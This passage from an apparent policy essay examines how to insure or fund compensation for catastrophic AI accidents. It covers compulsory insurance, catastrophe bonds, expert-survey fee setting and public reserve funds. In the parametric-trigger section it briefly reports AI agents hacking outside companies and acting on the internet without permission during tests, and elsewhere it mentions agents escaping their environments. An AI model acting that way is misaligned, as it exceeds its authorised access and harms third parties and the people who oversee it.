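Cristian Trout, who works for AIUC, has made the most detailed case for compulsory insurance. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes special liability rules for events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Victims would not have to prove negligence. Only the developer would owe damages, which would reduce litigation and limit how many of an insurer's customers one accident could affect. The law would also cap what the developer owed, because insurers would charge too much to cover unlimited liability. Trout doubts that a cap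 far above $200 billion would make developers any more careful, since they would probably just build less.

Trout gives four reasons for compulsion:

- Developers are partly judgment-proof, so liability alone does not make them careful enough.
- The most successful developers are probably the ones that most underestimate the danger. A yearly premium makes them pay for a risk they would otherwise ignore.
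- If insurance is voluntary, the riskiest developers are the keenest to buy it. This raises the price and drives safer developers away, which economists call adverse selection.
- Insurers would inspect developers, fund safety research and press for stricter rules.

Insurers often neglect safety research because their competitors benefit from it too. Trout expects AI catastrophe insurance to avoid this problem, because the possible losses are so large that insurers would have to pool their money in one joint insurer with no competitors.

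*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) narrows the proposal. Insurance makes accidents rarer only if the insurer's monitoring increases care by more than being covered reduces it. Trout thinks this is most likely for catastrophes, which executives tend to underestimate and ordinary market pressure does little to prevent. The duty to insure would therefore apply only to catastrophic losses and a few major developers. They would buy cover from a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own.

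Trout would not let a developer meet this duty with a captive that insures only its parent. Such a captive adds no outside money and is, as CSIS puts it, just "a balance sheet partition". It also has no independent owner with a reason to question the developer's safety practices. A mutual adds other developers' money and gives them a reason to question each other's safety practices, because each would lose money if another were careless.

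The law professor Mark Geistfeld objects to the liability rule that would accompany the insurance. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), he argues that strict liability for businesses could greatly increase the cost of insuring against injury and so harm the people it is meant to protect. A hospital's patients, for example, could pay for the developer's insurance through higher bills. This is a serious objection to strict liability for every AI injury, but a weaker one to Trout's narrower rule, because few patients could insure themselves against a catastrophe for less.

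A harder problem is finding insurers willing to sell enough cover. If Congress required $20 billion of cover and insurers offered only $300 million, the law would in effect ban frontier development. Congress could require only the amount on sale and raise the requirement as the market grew, but the early policies would then pay for little of the damage from a catastrophe. Trout accepts that private insurers cannot cover everything and expects governments to carry the uninsurable risk.

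### Why a rare disaster needs so much capital

A premium is what a customer pays for a policy. A loss reserve is the insurer's estimate of what it will eventually have to pay for accidents that have already happened. The insurer's capital is its assets minus its liabilities. This capital belongs to the shareholders, and the insurer uses it to pay claims when premiums are not enough.

The 1,000 policies in the first section show why capital matters. Each had a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. Suppose each claim costs $10 million, so the expected total is $100 million a year. Suppose also that investors want 8% a year more than a safe investment would pay them before they will put their money at risk. Leaving out the insurer's expenses, the figures are:

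| | Independent claims | All claims come from one faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims in a year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in the worst year in 200 | $190 million | $10 billion |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | $90 million | $9.9 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital at 8% | $7 million | $792 million |
| Premium per policy | $107,000 | $892,000 |

The expected loss is the same in both cases, but the correlated policies need 110 times as much capital and cost more than eight times as much. Few customers would pay $892,000 for a policy that pays out $100,000 a year on average.

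A risk has a heavy tail if rare, enormous losses account for much of its expected cost. If the tail is heavy enough, selling more policies makes an insurer less safe, because each new customer adds more to the potential catastrophic losses than to the money available to cover them. Trout and colleagues think the risk from AI agents may be becoming heavy-tailed. They estimate that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though they call the data noisy. Meanwhile, the worst incidents became more serious, from a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Three companies' models also account for more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could affect thousands of insured businesses.

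A large reinsurer, which insures other insurers, can reduce the cost of holding reserves by using the same capital to back several unrelated risks. Capital held against Florida hurricanes can also cover AI accidents, since the two will seldom happen in the same year. An insurer that covers only AI does not have this advantage.

### Why insurers do not save up for disasters

An insurer cannot rely on premiums saved in quiet years to cover a catastrophe, because the catastrophe may come before it has saved enough. Suppose it collects $100 million a year to cover a 1% annual chance of a $10 billion loss. After 30 years without a loss, it would have $3 billion, before interest. The chance of a loss within those 30 years is about one in four.

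The economists Dwight Jaffee and Thomas Russell explained in *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets, and Uninsurable Risks* (1997) why insurers seldom save even this much. Under American tax law, an insurer cannot deduct money it saves for a disaster that has not happened. At today's corporate tax rate of 21%, the $3 billion would shrink to less than $2.4 billion, and the insurer would also pay tax on the interest.

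Accounting rules cause a similar problem. The insurer cannot record a liability for a future hurricane or AI accident, so the savings look like ordinary profit and shareholders may ask for them as dividends. If the managers refuse, another company can buy the insurer, stop selling catastrophe cover and spend the money on something else.

Jaffee and Russell concluded that catastrophe insurance is scarce mainly because of these institutional obstacles. Governments could remove some of them. Under German accounting rules, for example, insurers build up equalization reserves in good years to cover losses in bad ones. American insurers mostly rely on reinsurance and on raising money after a disaster. They can also stop selling cover, as many did for terrorism after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

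### What insurers sell now

The specialist policies on sale in 2026 are far smaller than the test losses. Armilla, which sells AI insurance backed by firms in the Lloyd's of London market, offers up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, caps its policy for errors by AI models at $50 million. A $50 million payout would cover 2.5% of the $2 billion loss and 0.1% of the $50 billion loss. OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of cover, but one of the Financial Times' sources disputed that figure.

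George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He benefits when people think AI insurance is scarce, but Anthropic gave its investors a similar warning.

Even the specialist policies may not cover the accidents people worry about most. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* warns that some apply only to a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose decisions the customer cannot explain. An agent that broke out of its test environment would be acting outside its declared purpose, and its developer might not be able to explain its decisions.

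The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered by ordinary business policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover. In the $50 billion case, if each of the 10,000 businesses had $1 million of usable silent cover, their insurers would owe $10 billion without having charged anything for the AI risk.

Insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, part of Verisk, writes standard policy wording for American insurers. Its optional exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies took effect on January 1, 2026, and it is considering another for AI agents. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law. Many of these are presumably filings by the same insurer in several states. State regulators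 have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies, according to The Information, as cited by CSIS.

Some AI exclusions are worded very broadly. One proposed by the insurer W. R. Berkley would apply to any "actual or alleged use" of AI. If a chemical plant exploded and one injured worker claimed that AI scheduling software was partly to blame, the insurer could try to refuse the whole claim.

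Insurers do not have to use an approved exclusion, however, and so far they have used few. AIG has permission to exclude generative AI but says it has no plans to. Insurers that exclude it may lose customers. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October saying it would advise clients to look elsewhere if their insurer excluded AI.

### Nine tests of insurability

Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine tests in 1982 for whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied them to generative AI. It found that the technology fails three:

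| Test | What the Geneva Association found | Fails? |
|---|---|---|
| Losses occur at random | Without better testing, it is hard to tell whether failures are random | No |
| The largest possible loss is manageable | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt services on a massive scale | Yes |
| The average loss is moderate | Single incidents could do great financial damage | Yes |
| Losses are frequent enough to price | There is little data now, but there should be enough in the medium term | No |
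| The insurer knows about as much as the customer | Insurers struggle to check AI systems, and riskier customers want more cover | Yes |
| Premiums are adequate and affordable | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small businesses | No |
| Coverage limits are acceptable | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | No |
| Cover is consistent with public policy | Insuring harmful or biased content may conflict with social norms | No |
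| The law permits the cover | Rules on copyright, liability and AI are still changing | No |

A "No" can still indicate some difficulty. CSIS says generative AI is under strain on five tests and passes one. But it lists loss frequency among the three failures in one passage and average loss in another. The Geneva Association's own summary names average loss, maximum loss and unequal information. The association calls its ratings subjective and open to debate.

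The ratings mostly covered ordinary business risks such as copyright claims, bad advice and misinformation. For catastrophes, loss frequency should also be rated a failure. Insurers will soon have thousands of claims over chatbots that gave wrong answers, but they won't be able to use those claims to estimate how often to expect a $50 billion accident.

CSIS considers unequal information the most basic of the failures, because insurers could deal with the others more easily if they could see how their customers use AI. That is plausible for everyday claims, but for the largest losses, size is the harder problem. An insurer that knew a model had a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage would still need $50 billion to pay for it.

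### Will the market grow?

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that concerns about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that existing policies already cover much of this liability without mentioning AI, and that insurers will develop policies that cover it explicitly, as they did for cyber risk. Cyber insurance also began with small policies and is now, by their figure, a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They recommend looking at each kind of AI loss separately, so that trouble insuring one does not make all of them look uninsurable.

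Their argument is strong for the losses that most businesses face. Today's small policies are not good evidence of what insurers will offer in ten years. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to become mainstream. If the $16.6 billion is a year's premiums, all of it would cover only a third of a $50 billion accident. Critics of cyber insurance also say its growth did little for security.

Trout and colleagues are also optimistic. They think businesses using AI agents could buy cover in the billions by 2030, but only if insurers share data on incidents, agree on safety standards and policy wording, and keep testing their customers' systems. AIUC assembled the group that wrote the July 2026 report, including people from insurers, brokers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, though not every author endorses every claim.

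The report also proposes that insurers set prices by testing each customer's actual system and measuring how much the customer uses it. Past claims are a poor guide because the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months. Insurers would adjust the price for the system's safeguards and the industry it works in, and add a charge for the risk that many customers claim at once.

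For now, though, the report advises insurers to exclude correlated losses they cannot handle, such as those from failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. This would exclude the $50 billion test loss. The authors expect private insurers to offer limited cover for catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that. They suggest a mutual for frontier developers but do not expect traditional insurers to supply most of its money.

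### Catastrophe bonds

Investors have far more money than insurers do, and catastrophe bonds are one way to use it. Insurers already sell these bonds to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), an article by D. Reti and Gabriel Weil, proposes doing the same for AI. Weil is the law professor who proposed punitive damages for near misses. A $500 million bond would work like this:

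1. A developer sets up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to issue the bond and hold the money.
2. Investors pay $500 million for the bond. The vehicle keeps this money as collateral in safe investments such as government debt.
3. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which does the job of an insurance premium.
4. If a defined AI catastrophe happens, the vehicle releases some or all of the $500 million to pay for it, and the investors lose that amount. If nothing happens before the bond matures, they get their money back.

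Full collateral avoids the problems that Jaffee and Russell described. The $500 million is all available from the first day, and no shareholder or hostile buyer can take it. But full collateral is expensive, because each bond needs its own money. An insurer can use the same $50 billion to back ten developers, while ten separate $50 billion bonds would require $500 billion from investors.

The developer's coupon would depend partly on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of its safety practices. The index could influence a developer's behavior only if the bonds were large. Suppose a poor score raised the coupon by four percentage points. On a $500 million bond, this would cost the developer $20 million a year, too little to justify the $100 million of precautions in the earlier example. On $20 billion of bonds, it would cost $800 million a year, which is more than enough.

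Reti and Weil compare the index to credit ratings, which have not always been reliable. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and many bonds with top ratings failed. To avoid the same conflict of interest, someone other than the developers should pay for the safety scores.

### What would release the money

The article discusses three kinds of trigger. The bond could pay when a court awards damages, which would be accurate but slow. A parametric trigger would make it pay after an event that someone can measure quickly, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission. The bond could also pay once AI losses across the industry passed a threshold. Nobody would then have to prove which developer was responsible, but a careless developer would share the cost with careful ones.

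The events of summer 2026 show how hard it is to write a good parametric trigger. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in early August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside company during a test. The UK's AI Security Institute then reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had acted on the live internet without permission in 10 of 122 test runs. A bond that paid whenever a model gained unauthorized access might have paid out that summer, although nobody had suffered a catastrophic loss. A trigger that also required $1 billion of damage would have prevented such a payout, but victims would have received nothing until someone added up the damage.

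Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers. A technical failure would move the money into escrow, and the victims would receive it after a court confirmed who was liable. This would keep the money safe during a long lawsuit but would not shorten it.

### What $20 billion of bonds would cost

Reti and Weil estimate that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year. The coupon has to cover that 2% and also reward investors for taking a risk that they understand poorly. The authors set the reward at four to six times the expected loss, so the coupon is:

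2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

One proposal assumes that five large developers each pay $10 million a year. That $50 million would pay the coupons on about $350 million to $500 million of bonds. The proposal suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

At the same rates, $20 billion of bonds would cost $2 billion to $2.8 billion a year. The largest developers could afford this. Split among five of them, it would come to $400 million to $560 million each, which is less than 1% of the $70.7 billion Anthropic has to pay for computing within a year.

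A rich developer might still prefer a trust. On the earlier assumptions, keeping $20 billion in a trust costs $900 million a year. The developer would also lose its own money in an accident, which adds an expected loss of $400 million a year if the 2% estimate is right. The total of $1.3 billion a year is well below the cost of the bonds. Bonds make more sense for a developer that cannot spare $20 billion.

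All these figures depend on the 2%, which is the authors' own guess. The cost of the bonds rises in proportion to it:

| Expected loss in a year | Coupon | Yearly cost of $20 billion of bonds | Bonds that $50 million a year can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5–3.5% | $500–700 million | $1.4–2 billion |
| 1% | 5–7% | $1–1.4 billion | $710 million–$1 billion |
| 2% | 10–14% | $2–2.8 billion | $360–500 million |
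| 5% | 25–35% | $5–7 billion | $140–200 million |

We cannot tell from experience so far which row is right. About four years have passed without an AI catastrophe since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four such years would be 92% likely if the chance of a catastrophe were 2% a year, but there would still be a 1 in 16 chance of them if it were 50% a year. The models have also changed so much that we can infer little about the risk in 2027 from the risk in 2023.

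The 2% may be too low for five developers sharing one bond. If each had a 2% annual chance of causing a catastrophe that used up all the money, and the chances were independent, the bond would have a 9.6% annual chance of paying out. For the bond's risk to be 2%, each developer's risk would have to be about 0.4%.

But 2% may be too high for most of a $20 billion bond. A $1 billion accident is surely more likely than a $20 billion one, so investors who lost money only after the first $10 billion of damage would face a smaller risk. They might still demand a high coupon, because the probability of a very rare AI disaster is even harder to estimate.

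Finding enough investors could be difficult at any price. A hurricane seldom affects the stock market much, which is one reason pension funds and hedge funds like hurricane bonds. A $50 billion AI accident would probably cause AI shares to fall sharply, so investors could lose money on their bonds and shares at the same time. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but the cost would make the bonds less attractive.

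The paper also says that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this could be a sign that AI is more dangerous than developers or regulators have assumed. It could also just mean that investors could not tell how dangerous it is. Trout and colleagues point out that developers know far more about their models than investors do, so someone would still have to do costly inspections before a bond could sell.

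In July 2026, AI catastrophe bonds and a developers' mutual were still being described as ideas to explore, and the Wall Street Journal's October report on the AI insurance market mentioned neither. Cyber insurance is the closest comparison, and catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of its cover. At the same share, bonds would supply $100 million of every $20 billion of AI cover.

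## The case for a public fund built up in advance

A government could charge AI developers every year, keep the money in a fund and pay victims from it after a catastrophe. Governments already run such funds for oil spills and vaccine injuries, and many American states have them for leaking fuel tanks.

A public fund could be much cheaper than private cover. On Reti and Weil's figures, catastrophe bonds covering a 1% annual chance of a $50 billion loss would cost $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year, although the average loss is $500 million a year. The difference pays investors for taking the risk, and a government may not need that payment.

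### Spreading a loss over everyone

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind explained why in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970). Most people will pay something extra to avoid an uncertain loss, and for small risks the extra is roughly proportional to the square of the amount at stake. Suppose a loss has a standard deviation of σ (a measure of how uncertain it is), n people share it equally, and a measures how much each of them dislikes risk. The total cost of bearing the risk, on top of the average loss, is about:

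n × (a/2) × (σ/n)² = (a/2) × σ²/n

Doubling the number of people who share a loss halves each person's share. A $50 billion loss would bankrupt most companies, but split among America's roughly 130 million households, it comes to about $385 each, or less than $40 a year if the government spreads it over ten years.

The saving comes from dividing each risk among many people, not from covering many unrelated risks, as Arrow and Lind explain in a passage quoted by Gardner (1979) in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*. A government, unlike an insurer, therefore does not need different AI developers' accidents to be independent.

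The argument weakens as the loss grows. A $1 trillion loss is about $7,700 per household, which is no longer a small risk. Arrow and Lind also assumed that the public project's results were unrelated to people's other income, but a pathogen that closed businesses would cut incomes just as the loss had to be paid for. *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977) adds that the result requires the project to have no effect on tax revenue, which is often untrue. A disaster would reduce tax revenue while increasing what the government had to spend.

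### Why collect the money beforehand

Arrow and Lind's argument applies equally to a government that saves nothing and borrows after the disaster. The best reason to collect the money beforehand is that the firm responsible may not survive. Suppose five developers each pay $300 million a year for ten years, and then one causes a disaster and goes bankrupt. It has already contributed $3 billion. If the government had waited to collect, it would have had to charge the four survivors or taxpayers for that firm's share. European banks pay into a fund for failing banks partly for this reason.

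A government can also require every developer to pay into the fund, which stops the safest ones from leaving and raising the price for the rest. The fund can last longer than the companies that paid into it, so if an open-weight model caused a disaster eight years after its developer had closed, the victims could still claim compensation.

### Trout's compulsory indemnity

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that developers pay the government to cover disasters too large for private insurers. An indemnity is a promise to pay someone else's losses. The program would work like this:

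1. The government sets a threshold for effective compute, which is the number of operations used in training multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms. Every developer that trains a model above the threshold must join.
2. An agency estimates how much harm various disasters would do.
3. The agency regularly surveys independent experts and the developers, perhaps once a year. It might ask how likely a model trained with a given amount of compute is to cause a particular disaster within a given time. A developer that skips the survey cannot train a new frontier model until it has taken part in another.
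4. The agency uses the answers to set a scale of fees, which stays fixed until the next survey. Developers pay a fee for each training run.
5. The government spends the fees on AI programs in the public interest, including safety research.

If the survey estimated a 1% chance that one training run would cause a $50 billion disaster, the developer would pay a $500 million fee for that risk, even if it could never cover the damage itself.

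Trout wants fees to follow risk because an earlier American program tied them to risk poorly. The government charged nuclear plants for its indemnity by multiplying their maximum power output by a fixed number, so once an operator had chosen the size of its plant, running it more safely did not lower the fee.

Trout's own fee could have the same weakness, because he recommends basing it on effective compute. If two developers trained equally large models, the one that spent $100 million on precautions would pay as much as the one that spent nothing. The survey could avoid this by asking about each developer separately, and Trout mentions individualized fees. But the experts would then need to know what precautions each developer had taken, information that insurers find hard to get.

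### Paying people to answer honestly

Nobody can check an estimate of a 1% risk soon after an expert gives it. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004 for questions whose answers nobody can verify. As *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains, each person states what they believe and predicts how everyone else will answer.

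The method pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer that 50% of people choose. It scores well if the average prediction was 25%, and badly if it was 75%. The formula for this part, the information score, is:

ln(share of people who gave the answer ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares)

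The geometric mean averages the predictions by multiplying them instead of adding them. In the example, the scores are ln(0.50 ÷ 0.25) = 0.69 and ln(0.50 ÷ 0.75) = −0.41.

A prediction score rewards people for accurately predicting how others answer. For each possible answer, the agency multiplies the answer's actual share by ln(predicted share ÷ actual share), then adds the results. A perfect prediction scores zero, and any other prediction scores below zero. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) defines the total score as the prediction score plus α times the information score, where α is a weight the organizer chooses.

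An example shows why experts benefit from answering honestly. Suppose the agency asks them whether a planned model is dangerous, and everyone initially considers both answers equally likely. If the model is dangerous, 60% of experts will have seen a warning sign in their own work, compared with 20% if it isn't.

An expert who has seen a warning sign now thinks there is a 75% chance that the model is dangerous, and so expects 50% of the experts to answer "yes". An expert who has seen nothing thinks the chance is 33% and expects 33% to answer "yes". If everyone else is honest, the information scores are:

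| Answer | Score if the model is dangerous | Score if it is safe | Average score expected by an expert who saw a warning sign | Average score expected by an expert who saw none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| "No" | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 0.05 |

Both experts do best by telling the truth. The expert who saw a warning sign expects more "yes" answers than the others predict, because some of them saw nothing.

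### Where the survey could fail

Developers have a reason to lie, since a lower estimate means a lower fee. Suppose 100 people answer and the fee follows their average estimate. If the honest average would give a fee of $500 million, a developer that reported no risk could save about $5 million. In the table, an expert who saw a warning sign gains about 0.3 points by answering honestly, so the agency would have to pay more than $16 million a point to outweigh the saving.

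Trout suggests either raising the payments dramatically or leaving a developer's estimate out of the calculation of its own fee. The second option is much cheaper, but a developer could then gain by exaggerating the risk to raise its rivals' fees. Trout would also fine developers for colluding, reward whistleblowers, and ensure that most respondents were independent experts.

The scoring method has limits even when nobody has a conflict of interest. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) lists two conditions from Prelec's work in which the advantage of answering honestly shrinks toward zero. First, people may already know how common each opinion is. Trout would stop participants from surveying experts just before the official survey, but researchers have already published large surveys of expert opinion on AI risk. Second, people may give the same answer for different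 reasons. One expert may fear engineered pathogens and another agents that escape control, so the agency would need to ask about each disaster separately.

People can also answer honestly and be wrong. Trout says the available studies support the method but that it needs more tests. The survey could still be useful, because the agency would have to ask somebody how large the risk was, and paying for honest answers is probably better than asking for free.

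### A program that spends its fees

Safety research often helps every developer, so each one would rather let its rivals pay. Trout would use quadratic financing to encourage them all to contribute. To decide how much a project gets, the government adds up the square roots of the contributions to it and squares the total. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million and nobody else contributes, the government adds nothing.

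This may be a good use of the money, but the money would no longer be there for victims. If the government collected $500 million a year in fees for 20 years, it would take in $10 billion and might spend it all. If a $50 billion disaster then happened, the government would have to find the full $50 billion through borrowing, taxes or cuts elsewhere.

Trout's program would therefore hold no reserve unless the government saved some of the fees. Trout describes it as a Pigouvian tax, which makes a company pay for harm it may do to others. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could use developers' contributions for programs to manage disruption caused by AI. They add that a government promising help in advance can ask for something in return, such as better security. The government's promise would be worth a great deal to victims, but no money would be set aside to keep it.

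### What to base the levy on

A government that wanted to save the money would have to decide how to divide the cost among developers. Each of the main choices has a different weakness:

| Basis | How the government would measure it | How a developer could pay less | Who might pay too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Audited accounts | Sell less, or report sales under another part of the business | A small or open-weight developer with a dangerous model |
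| Training compute | Records of chips and training runs | Train smaller models | A developer that makes an existing model more dangerous with little extra training |
| Assessed risk | Surveys, tests and inspections | Reduce the risk, or persuade the assessors that it is low | A developer whose dangers the assessors miss |

A levy on revenue is the easiest to collect because it follows ability to pay, but on its own it gives developers no reason to be careful. A discount for good precautions could give them one. Under a 1% levy, a developer with $30 billion of revenue would owe $300 million. If good precautions halved the charge, the developer would save $150 million, more than the $100 million the precautions cost in the earlier example. The government would still need a way to check the precautions.

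The rate determines how soon the fund would be useful. Suppose the developers it covers earn $150 billion a year, roughly what the leading companies earn at their late-2026 pace. Without interest or growth in revenue, the fund would take this long to reach each test loss:

| Levy | Collected each year | Time to reach $2 billion | Time to reach $50 billion | Time to reach $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
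| 1% | $1.5 billion | 16 months | 33 years | 667 years |
| 5% | $7.5 billion | 3 months | 6.7 years | 133 years |
| 10% | $15 billion | 7 weeks | 3.3 years | 67 years |

If the chance of a $50 billion disaster is 1% a year, there is a 28% chance that one will happen during the 33 years a 1% levy would take to fill the fund. With a 10% levy, that chance falls to about 3%.

Interest at 4% would shorten the 33 years to about 22. If revenue grew by 30% a year, a 1% levy would raise $50 billion in about nine years even without interest. But the risk might also grow as developers sold more, so $50 billion could be too little by the time the fund reached it.

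A 10% levy would be heavy for companies that spend most of their money on computing. It could end once the fund was full, but developers that started later would then be protected without having paid. Charging newcomers an entry fee would solve this, though it would make it harder for them to compete.

### The oil spill fund

In March 2026, China issued guidelines on risk reserves for technology insurance, which covers far more than AI. American funds for other dangers have a longer record.

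Congress set up the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund in 1986 and began funding it in 1990 with a tax of 5 cents per barrel of oil, after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons in Alaska. The fund pays for federal cleanup and compensates people for certain losses. The government then tries to recover the money from whoever caused the spill, so oil companies still have a reason to be careful.

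The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund had $9.6 billion at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, up from $485 million in 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). It earned $362 million in interest in 2024, more than it had been spending each year, so it has more than enough for ordinary spills.

But the fund could cover only a small part of the cost of a very large spill. Congress limits spending on any one incident to $1.5 billion so that a single spill cannot empty the fund. BP and the other companies responsible for the Deepwater Horizon spill paid about $67 billion themselves. If they had been unable to pay, a fund with today's limit could have covered only about 2% of the cost. A fund with the same limit could cover 75% of the $2 billion AI loss and 3% of the $50 billion one.

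The tax has also been unreliable. It expired in 1994, came back in 2006, expired again in 2018 and came back in 2020. The IRS confirmed that the latest rate, 9 cents a barrel, expired on December 31, 2025. The Tax Adviser notes that Congress may well revive the tax, as it has before. With so much in the fund, a pause does little immediate harm, but a new AI fund could not withstand an 11-year loss of income like the first lapse.

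The fund can also pay for spills of oil that the tax does not cover, such as crude from oil sands, which the IRS decided in 2011 was exempt. An AI fund could have the same gap if it paid for any AI disaster but charged only developers with large revenues. Victims of a disaster caused by a free open-weight model would then rely on money from its developer's competitors.

### Superfund after its taxes lapsed

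Superfund is the federal program for cleaning up land contaminated with hazardous chemicals when the company responsible has disappeared or cannot do the work. Congress created it in 1980 and paid for much of it with taxes on oil, chemicals and, later, corporate income. Those taxes expired at the end of 1995.

The fund had several billion dollars at the time, so the cleanups continued. By 2003 it had spent almost all of it, and the program then depended mainly on what Congress gave it from general taxes each year. The Government Accountability Office found that this annual funding fell from about $2 billion in 1999 to $1.1 billion in 2013, after adjusting for inflation. The program finished fewer cleanups, and taxpayers paid to clean up more of the pollution that industry had caused.

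Congress brought back the chemical taxes in 2022 and the oil tax in 2023, after more than 25 years in which the companies whose industries had created the need for the fund paid none of these taxes. The oil tax is 18 cents a barrel for 2026 and rises with inflation. If Congress let an AI levy lapse after ten years without a catastrophic incident, developers that entered the market afterwards might pay nothing toward the risk they added.

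### California's Wildfire Fund

California's wildfire fund is a closer comparison for AI, because in both cases one accident can cost more than the company responsible can easily pay. Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), the state's largest utility, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 after fires linked to its equipment. That July, California created the fund to help its three large private utilities pay for damage from future fires.

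A utility whose equipment starts a fire pays the first $1 billion of claims in a year. The fund then reimburses it for eligible claims above that amount. If the state's regulator later finds that the utility acted imprudently, the utility may have to repay some or all of the money. Shareholders and customers split the cost of the fund. Customers pay their part through a charge that raises $902.4 million a year, or about $78 for each of 11.5 million customers.

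Papers for an August 2026 meeting of the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), which oversees the fund, put its original capacity at about $21 billion, including money that utilities and their customers have yet to pay. By June 30, 2026, the fund had received $14.7 billion and paid out $1.13 billion, all for two PG&E fires.

The Eaton Fire alone could use up the rest of the fund, according to the fund's chief financial officer. The fire started on January 7, 2025, killed 19 people and destroyed about 9,400 buildings near Los Angeles. The leading theory is that an idle Southern California Edison power line became energized and started it. Estimates of the insured losses run from $7 billion to $22.8 billion, and people also had uninsured losses. Edison may not owe all of this. Two publicly reported settlements with insurers averaged 55 cents on the dollar.

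Edison has begun paying victims through its own program, and the fund is due to reimburse it later. By October 30, 2026, Edison had offered about $1.1 billion and paid more than $625 million, according to T&D World's *Eaton Fire Claims Reach Yearly High as SCE Deadline Nears* (2026). The fund is probably one reason Edison has avoided bankruptcy so far, though this is hard to prove from one company.

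### Replacing money that one fire could use up

California responded with a law called SB 254 in September 2025, which promised up to $18 billion for later fires. The money would come from three places:

- $9 billion from customers between 2036 and 2045, if the regulator approves the charge;
- $5.1 billion from the utilities, at $300 million a year from 2029 to 2045;
- $3.9 billion more from the utilities if the new account seems likely to run out.

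The account held nothing on June 30, 2026. It will start collecting only if the fund's administrator decides by the end of 2028 that it is needed. The state can borrow against future charges, but most of the $18 billion is currently a plan to collect money.

The fund may also be too small. A state-commissioned study estimated that it would need $36 billion to have a 75% chance of lasting 20 years. The state had decades of data on fires, but nobody could calculate a similar figure for AI with much confidence.

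When a fund runs low, its supporters can ask for more money or try to reduce what it has to pay. Governor Gavin Newsom tried the second in 2026, with a plan to reduce what utilities owed insurers, local governments and some victims. Opponents called it a corporate bailout, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facing protests, Newsom drops most of plan limiting utility wildfire liabilities* (2026). In late August he agreed to a deal that dropped most of the plan, leaving the utilities' liability largely unchanged, and added a program to pay survivors faster. Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers strike wildfire deal that leaves out most of Newsom’s big demands* (2026) reports that his supporters still fear another catastrophic fire could drain the fund and threaten to bankrupt the utilities.

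### What is in a trust fund

California's fund holds its own cash and investments, but federal trust funds work differently. When a company pays a tax earmarked for the oil spill fund, the Treasury can spend the cash on roads, pensions or anything else Congress has approved. In return, it credits the fund with Treasury securities, which are the government's promises to repay the money with interest.

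If the fund needs $1 billion for a spill, it returns $1 billion of securities to the Treasury. The Treasury then has to raise the cash by taxing or by borrowing from the public. A government without a trust fund would have to raise the cash the same way.

The securities still have some value to victims. They record how much the industry has paid, and the law can let the fund spend that amount without a new vote in Congress. The levy may also have reduced government borrowing, leaving more room to borrow after a disaster. But if the government used the levy to spend more, it would have no more money for the disaster than if it had never collected the levy.

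An AI fund could avoid this problem by keeping its money outside the federal budget, in cash and foreign government bonds. It should not buy technology shares, which might collapse just when victims needed the money. Holding outside assets would make the fund a true reserve, but the government would have to borrow more for its other spending.

### Objections

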